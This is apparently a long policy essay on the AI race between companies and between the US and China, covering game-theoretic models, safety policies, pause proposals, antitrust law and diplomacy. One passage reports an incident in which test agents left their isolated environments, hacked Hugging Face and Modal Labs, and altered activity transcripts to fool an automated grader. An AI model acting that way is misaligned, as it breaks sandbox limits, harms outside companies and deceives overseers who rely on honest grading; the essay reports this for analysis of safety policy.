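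Coe and Vaynman find that two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether one of them was arming, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other responded. The obstacle is that inspectors would also learn other things, which a rival could exploit. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its secrecy convinced others that it was hiding weapons and contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on German arms without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which rivals could count by ordinary spying.

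AI shares features with both the easy and the hard cases. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing fissile material, which requires a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. Training the largest AI models is more like producing fissile material, because it takes enormous data centres, while improving the algorithms is more like making the bombs. Inspections also carry less risk where civilian firms with no role in national security own the sites, but this is less true of American AI companies as the armed forces buy more from them. The US Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

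A race makes an AI developer's secrets more valuable, and inspection therefore riskier for the developer. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. An inspector who took training methods home would add to that. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, not the risk of leaked secrets, so his model probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

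### Promises that a stronger country could break

Racing also makes each side expect the balance of power to change, which makes promises hard to believe. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell helped make this "commitment problem" a standard explanation of war.

Suppose two countries divide benefits worth 10 a year for 20 years. If they fought now, the weaker country would get 3 a year, the stronger would get 5, and the war would destroy the rest. Both would do better if the stronger country promised the weaker one 4 a year and kept 6. But without a war, the stronger country will soon have an AI system that leaves its rival able to insist on only 1 a year, and nobody will then be able to make it give more. Even if the stronger country handed over everything in the first year, the weaker would get 10 + 19 × 1 = 29 in total, compared with 20 × 3 = 60 from fighting. The weaker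 country may therefore fight, or race, even though it believes that its rival means the promise today.

Plans in which the winner of an AI race shares the benefits depend on a promise that other countries may be unable to enforce once they have lost. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to gain a clear lead and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The strategy Amodei described in 2024, which Transformer calls a "carrot and stick" approach, would give authoritarian countries access to AI's economic benefits if they became democratic and confront them with a superior military if they did not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that AGI might allow countries to make binding commitments, but that would come too late to reassure anyone about who builds it first.

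Good monitoring can solve a commitment problem if the forbidden activity is what shifts the balance of power. As Coe and Vaynman explain, a state that can see its rival arming can threaten a response that is sure to follow, so the rival has no reason to start. Monitoring helps less if power shifts through activities the agreement allows. In Gan's scenario, both countries pause AI development but keep adding computing power. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After both countries had followed the rules for two years, it would need less than six.

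### The leader's fear and the follower's suspicion

A state or company that is ahead fears that if it agrees to slow down, its rival will use the pause to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. They argue that China wants limits on AI because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law.

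The follower has reasons for suspicion too. If both countries stop where they are, the follower gives up its chance to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people. A Chinese official who saw American proposals for limits alongside such advice could reasonably conclude that the limits, like the export controls, were meant to keep China behind.

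The leader may overestimate how quickly it would lose its position. Much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap narrows. So in Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

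Even when both sides expect to gain from a deal, each may wait for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that each party wants the shared benefits of cooperation but also the best deal it can get. A leader that expects to be further ahead next year would rather negotiate then, and so would a follower that expects to have caught up. Both can hold these expectations at once because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles.

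### Companies inside states

Governments that want to slow down also have to restrain their companies, which are racing each other. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among perhaps five companies and the other between the two superpowers. The people in each race can cite the other as their reason to keep going. A company can oppose a safety law by arguing that it would help China, and a government may hesitate to propose limits to China because its lead depends on its companies.

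This argument has been used in American politics since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the government's planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, Transformer reports, including to support looser copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which a Republican and a Democrat both said that America had to beat China. Sam Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

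These companies have an obvious interest in the argument, but it has some merit. In Gan's scenario, a rule that caps one country's monthly risk lowers the chance that its own developers cause a catastrophe, but raises the risk for the world as a whole if the other country keeps racing. The rule delays the leader late in development, when both countries' systems are powerful, and gives the follower time to catch up. Domestic rules that spread the delay more evenly do not have this effect in the model, so the results support choosing rules carefully rather than having none.

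Companies also disagree about what winning would require. Amodei has called for tighter limits on selling chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A government can therefore learn little about the national interest from a company's appeal to competition with China.

Because these races are nested, it is hard to sequence national laws and an international agreement. The agreement needs national laws to enforce it, but opponents of those laws can point out that no international agreement exists yet.

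### Less time to negotiate

Racing shortens the time available for negotiations. The two superpowers took from 1963 to 1967 to agree on weapons in space. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. Talks that began at the start of takeoff and moved at the pace of the space negotiations would be less than half finished when takeoff ended.

A short deadline also weakens the reasons for keeping a deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because they expect to benefit from restraint for years. If both sides think one system will settle the contest in two years, they have few future benefits to lose by cheating.

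The United States and China may also disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. Officials who believe AGI is decades away may see an urgent American proposal as a pretext. American officials are divided too. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

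Agreement is still possible when timelines are short. Political scientist Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to a New Books Network summary, that uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or social unrest can open the way to arms control. But negotiators cannot arrange for such an opening to come before transformative AI is developed.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

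Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes in a later paper, *The most dangerous fiction*, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence came almost entirely from American actors.

The stag hunt shows how such a story could become self-fulfilling. In the example at the start, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If each puts that chance at 60 per cent and a series of speeches about winning then lowers both estimates to 40, both will switch to racing, although the technology has not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because both would be racing already. In a stag hunt where mutual restraint is far more valuable, as in Katzke and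 Futerman's version, the speeches would have to lower the estimates below one in nine. Race talk can therefore cause a race only where the choice between racing and holding back is already fairly close.

The evidence on China's aims comes mostly from its public plans. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted attempt to centralize control of computing power, as a state project to build AGI would need to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese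 AGI to justify it.

Other facts suggest that China may be racing. It said in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although Transformer notes that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones. Public plans also reveal little about secret projects, and a country could seek great power through AI without aiming for AGI. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that China competes mainly on innovation and platforms, installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Those strengths could help it turn advanced AI into economic or military power even if another country built the AI first.

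The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, up to early 2026, the Chinese government did not appear to be running a crash programme for AGI. Much of the case comes from a small group, since the Transformer article draws on research its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Their finding that race talk benefits American companies is well documented, but it does not show that the talk is false.

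There is less evidence that the talk changes behaviour in China. In the summer of 2025, the American researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the US government published its AI Action Plan, whose first line says the country is racing for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Edemilson Paraná makes a broader version of the claim in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that China's resulting advances persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions. That is a plausible security dilemma, but in his account chips and export controls contribute to it at least as much as words do.

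### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Critics, including Heather Roff in 2019 and Paul Scharre in 2021, have also objected that "arms race" is the wrong name for competition over AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology used mostly for civilian work. An article in Lawfare adds that the competition has no finishing line, and that racing ahead often speeds up rivals too, because they copy advances quickly. Scharre nevertheless warned that people who believe they are in an arms race may cut short their testing. The incentives and beliefs create this danger even if "arms race" is the wrong name.

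AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not prove that speed is in their own interest, because they may have misjudged their strategic situation. Someone who calls AI development a race may also assume that rivals' behaviour is fixed and give up on changing it, when the rivals could be open to persuasion.

Dodge and Hochberg draw a very different conclusion from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology. They say that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, which cannot be done with AI. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would see no change. They call AI arms control a "category error" and want the United States to go as quickly as possible. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article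 that contains this argument, from a conversation with one of them.)

Their point about models is strong, but an agreement could limit the inputs. They say nobody can inspect or cap computing power either, yet their plan depends on controlling who gets advanced chips, which requires governments to track those chips. They answer that present controls leak badly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Such leaks would hurt an agreement more than they would hurt a blockade, because a blockade that stops most chips still slows a rival, while a single hidden data centre might be enough to defeat an agreement.

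*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) also describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI, but it proposes new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Any such arrangement would face the dilemma described in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), in which states want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

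Dodge and Hochberg's historical argument is harder to answer. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, but they lacked the will to stop it. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says that Washington often keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that catches its rival cheating always stops rewarding it. But if real governments do not respond to cheating, better detection will not make a rival comply.

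### Why enemies sometimes agree

Some sceptics go further and argue that hostile states cannot agree on serious limits at all. Dodge and Hochberg cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that arms control must fail for this reason. But Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who helped found the modern study of arms control, defined it in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Arms control is meant for hostile states, so their hostility alone does not prove that it will fail.

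The parties also do not need to share a purpose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate, which are to reduce weapons, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage over the other side. The Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China hopes to gain from limits on AI. If they are right, the United States had a similar motive in 1972. China's motives would matter less than whether an agreement still left both countries better off.

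Two features of the AI race favour an agreement. Gan cites 1985 work by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who found that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and the shared stake is large. A pause between the United States and China would meet both conditions.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a large enough shared danger can make up for weak inspections, because a cheat has more to lose if the deal collapses. In the earlier example, arming succeeds 20 per cent of the time and A must detect 44 per cent of attempts. If a new danger from uncontrolled competition doubles what the two states save by keeping the deal, so that *S* rises from 20 to 40, and the gain from successful arming stays the same, the inequality holds when A detects only about 9 per cent of attempts.

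However, both sides have to believe in the danger, and evidence of it may also show them how much they could gain from the technology. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A government could take this as a reason to negotiate, and when the two presidents met that September, they did agree to use talks on AI to prevent its misuse. But Dodge and Hochberg ask why an adversary would want to limit such a capability. An accident that harmed the AI's own maker would be clearer evidence of the danger, but it might come too late.

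### What depends on the lead and the danger

Secrecy makes it hard to prove compliance in any race where rivals can copy one another, however large the lead or the danger. Companies operating in rival states can also cite foreign competition to resist domestic rules, even if they exaggerate it. Transparency conflicts with security in almost every race, but less so when states can check compliance without sending inspectors, as the great powers could with warships.

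Commitment problems depend much more on the expected advantage. If the country that comes second is still rich, armed and able to bargain, the winner has little power to break its promises. But promises about what happens afterwards offer little reassurance if the first transformative system brings a decisive advantage. Time pressure also depends on the expected advantage, because missing a deadline matters less when a country can recover from coming second.

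A large lead can make an agreement harder or easier to reach. The leader has more to give up, and its rival has more reason to suspect that the agreement is meant to keep it behind, but the leader also has longer to respond if the rival cheats. Two countries that are nearly level have little lead to give up but very little time to react to cheating.

Talk of a race has its greatest effect when the danger is moderate. At that level of hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm does what it expects the other to do. By the same logic, a government that says it is already in a race, and persuades its rival that it will never slow down, may lead the rival to race too.

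## What companies and governments have done so far

In 2026 some of the companies in the AI race slowed down, but only for weeks at a time. Their decisions allow a first comparison of models of AI races with real behaviour. The main question is whether a company held back because of its rivals' actions or because of a problem in its own laboratory. The American and Chinese governments also talked about AI, but neither agreed to develop it more slowly.

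### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. The rules required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy such models without those safeguards, regardless of what other developers did.

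Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the most careless developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

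| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor near the frontier has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
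| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic lists the first three situations, and the fourth follows from them. The first two commitments cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce in one year as much AI progress as two years brought at the 2018 to 2024 rate.

Under these rules, Anthropic acts like a hunter who stays at his post only while he can see all the others at theirs. The rules resemble the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the leader in that model expects its follower to keep to the safe pace after catching up. Anthropic does not expect this of its competitors, so a single careless one at the frontier releases it from the second commitment. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

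Anthropic wrote in the same document that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its managers therefore acted on what they expected rivals to do, before any rival had forced them to. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

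Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic's announcement of the new policy (2026) also says that dangerous capabilities had proved hard to recognise. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. According to RAND, the strictest level of security, meant to stop the best state hackers, was "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would have had these problems too, although it could have waited for clearer evidence.

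The change may also be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not drop them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, nevertheless calls version 3 the most significant update to the policy so far.

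OpenAI and Google DeepMind did follow Anthropic's original example in one respect, by adopting broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 policy. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top". But a company can publish a framework without slowing down, and Anthropic says that even the safeguards it has introduced so far came at a reasonable cost. The response to the 2023 policy therefore shows that rivals will copy precautions that are easy to adopt, but it provides little evidence about whether they would copy more burdensome ones.

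### An offer, an accident and a letter

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might be approaching recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without meaningful human oversight.

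*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conditional offer to pause. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and could prove it. It thought pausing alone would achieve little except to change who was in the lead. A credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to take part, each able to check that the others had stopped. It would also need rules for what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. These conditions were not in place, so the offer did not require Anthropic to do anything at the time. It was still more specific than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every laboratory to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused.

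A month later, an accident led to an actual pause. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents (copies of the AI working on their own) began to communicate through a software repository that their supposedly isolated environments shared. They hacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the benchmark's answers, and then altered the transcripts of their activity to fool the automated grader. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a Reuters report cited by the American broadcaster VOA. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

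OpenAI stopped training its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks, and it put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman told reporters that a security breach had forced the pause and that it was the first breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reported.

No rival had slowed down first, so this restraint was unilateral. A developer never gains by stopping alone in a plain prisoner's dilemma, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can if the hazard is high enough. An accident is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the hazard.

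However, two weeks is too short for a strong test of the theory. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months. At that rate, even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for two weeks, its rivals would have gained only about 8 per cent in task length. A company whose product had just broken into two other companies might well accept falling that far behind for ordinary business reasons.

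Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November, in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that the delay would last at least six weeks and was meant to improve security and alignment. At METR's rate, rivals would gain about 27 per cent in task length during a six-week standstill, though a company that delays only pretraining can keep working on everything else. Amodei had already written in September that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. Anthropic may therefore have been responding to OpenAI's accident rather than its pause. A small accident that warns everyone could make several companies more careful at once, without any agreement or trust between them. The models of racing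 leave out this possibility, because their disasters either end the game or harm only the player who took the risk.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The website lists 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

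The letter came soon after the accident, but its signatories gave as their reasons the leading companies' belief that they might be close to automating AI research and the intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This could make a difference in a stag hunt, because a manager who sees a rival's chief scientist call for restraint has some reason to think the rival would join in. But many of the signatories do not control their company's budget, and none of the companies promised to match another's restraint. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing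 coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve lasting military superiority. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

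Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain how he reached this forecast from a test with the safeguards turned off. This is a fair criticism of the forecast's date and scale, but a weaker one of the underlying concern, because the agents attacked real companies outside the test.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying closely, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. One of the best arguments for racing has been that safety researchers need capable systems to study. If they now have such systems, they lose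 less by waiting for the next one, and the same argument supports slowing down.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whether or not others followed. Amodei said that pacing did not mean stopping training.

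Altman responded the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, as The Indian Express reports. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors too, but did not want a handful of organisations to control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

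A competitor quickly matched Anthropic, but only on evaluators, the step that does not require anybody to slow down. Evaluators could still be valuable, because restraint is easier to sustain when rivals cannot hide their progress. But they can only report how fast a company is moving, so somebody still has to start holding back.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September has a similar gap. Its voluntary controls and audits resemble Amodei's first step, but it lacks the speed limit that was part of his second. In his September essay, he wrote that regulating all the leading American companies was the most effective way to pace AI, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. His 30 November sequel sets out five principles for such a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

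Many critics doubted Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race leads to bad outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. Il Foglio sees a familiar way of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative expects the rules to crush small companies that cannot afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion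 over five years.

The models cannot show what Amodei wants, because a leader that fears catastrophe and a leader that wants to protect its position may both ask for a common rule. The rule's details are better evidence. Paperwork and audits burden small companies most, so a self-interested leader might welcome them. A limit on how fast the most advanced systems may improve would bind the leader first and let followers catch up by copying. So the critics' suspicion is more convincing about the evaluators than about the speed limit, unless the limit also stops followers from closing the gap.

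Others in the industry came to share at least some of Amodei's fear. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he published an essay on 22 November warning that people could lose control of superintelligence, and called for researchers to leave the "default path".

### Whether competitors may agree on a pace

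*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss jointly limiting the pace of AI development. Altman disagreed the next day, saying that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Felstead, a specialist in antitrust law, explains why a joint pause could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefit, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, without considering any justification. A joint pause might be treated this way because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

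The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until the danger is resolved. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Felstead considers three ways of arranging such a pause.

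- Each company decides for itself, under public pressure. This raises little legal concern, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a formal agreement to pause. A court might condemn this automatically as a restriction of output.
- Each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

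Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties would make a pause work, but they also make it legally dangerous because they help to prove that an agreement exists.

Companies could argue that they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. When a society of engineers said its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would lead to unsafe work, the court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials promised restraint.

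Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead saw no sign of such a law in June. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could at least clarify when a safety pause would receive a full hearing.

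American politicians disagree on whether such help is desirable. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged the laboratories to work together, writing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). But Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because competitors could use it as cover for ordinary collusion, and prefers a narrow one with conditions.

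Altman and Amodei can both be right, because they were talking about different measures. A company needs no exemption to admit evaluators or to slow down by itself, but it may need one to agree with a rival on how fast both will go. If so, the law blocks an explicit agreement but leaves room for tacit restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain such restraint if the danger is high enough and neither can hide its progress for long. It would be harder among five or six companies, since each would have to watch all the others, and any one of them could undo it by refusing to hold back.

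### Competition or confidence

OpenAI and Anthropic acted after accidents and signs that AI research was being automated, and competitors copied the measures that did little to slow them down. No company clearly lost its place in the race because of a pause. This is roughly what the models of AI races predict.

But it would also happen if the companies' managers thought the danger was still modest, in which case they might have gone just as fast without rivals. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how quickly OpenAI or Anthropic would have developed AI without competition, which nobody can observe. The companies' stated reasons are only limited evidence, because blaming a rival is a convenient excuse for a profitable decision.

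Testimony that does not flatter an employer is somewhat stronger evidence. Yeni Şafak reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in the week of Amodei's essay because he thought AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety. The 1,171 signatories of the employees' letter also described the competitive pressure as intense. These people can describe how the pressure feels from inside the companies, but not how many more months the companies would have spent on precautions without it.

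### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Woodside, California. Their officials followed up with talks in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

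The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to keep its technological advantage, though it licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processor. Export controls are a competitive measure, because they slow one side and leave the other free to continue. They could still make the world safer if the United States used the extra time to proceed more cautiously, but it has not promised to do that.

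The chip controls seem to have had an effect. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, says the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain about their lack of computing power, and that some doubt they will ever catch up. He therefore does not believe that China lags by choice. But the controls do not prevent the copying of American models. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors, though not the Chinese government, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil them.

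In November 2024 the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal". The promise was probably easy to make, since neither government is likely to want software deciding whether to launch, and it restricts one use of AI without affecting how fast anyone develops it. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

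The Trump administration's attitude toward AI talks with China changed in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The model's capability, which Anthropic had demonstrated, alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing and did more to revive the talks than any diplomatic argument. Before Trump's visit to China that May, officials from the two governments quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI.

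The American and Chinese governments were both alarmed, but they still disagreed about the race. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all contest. Chinese officials could reply that American companies were creating the danger by trying to reach AGI first. Remler was worried because he expected China to present itself as the weaker party and ask for concessions, as it did in the talks over its entry to the World Trade Organization. Washington now thinks those talks put American companies at a disadvantage.

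When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

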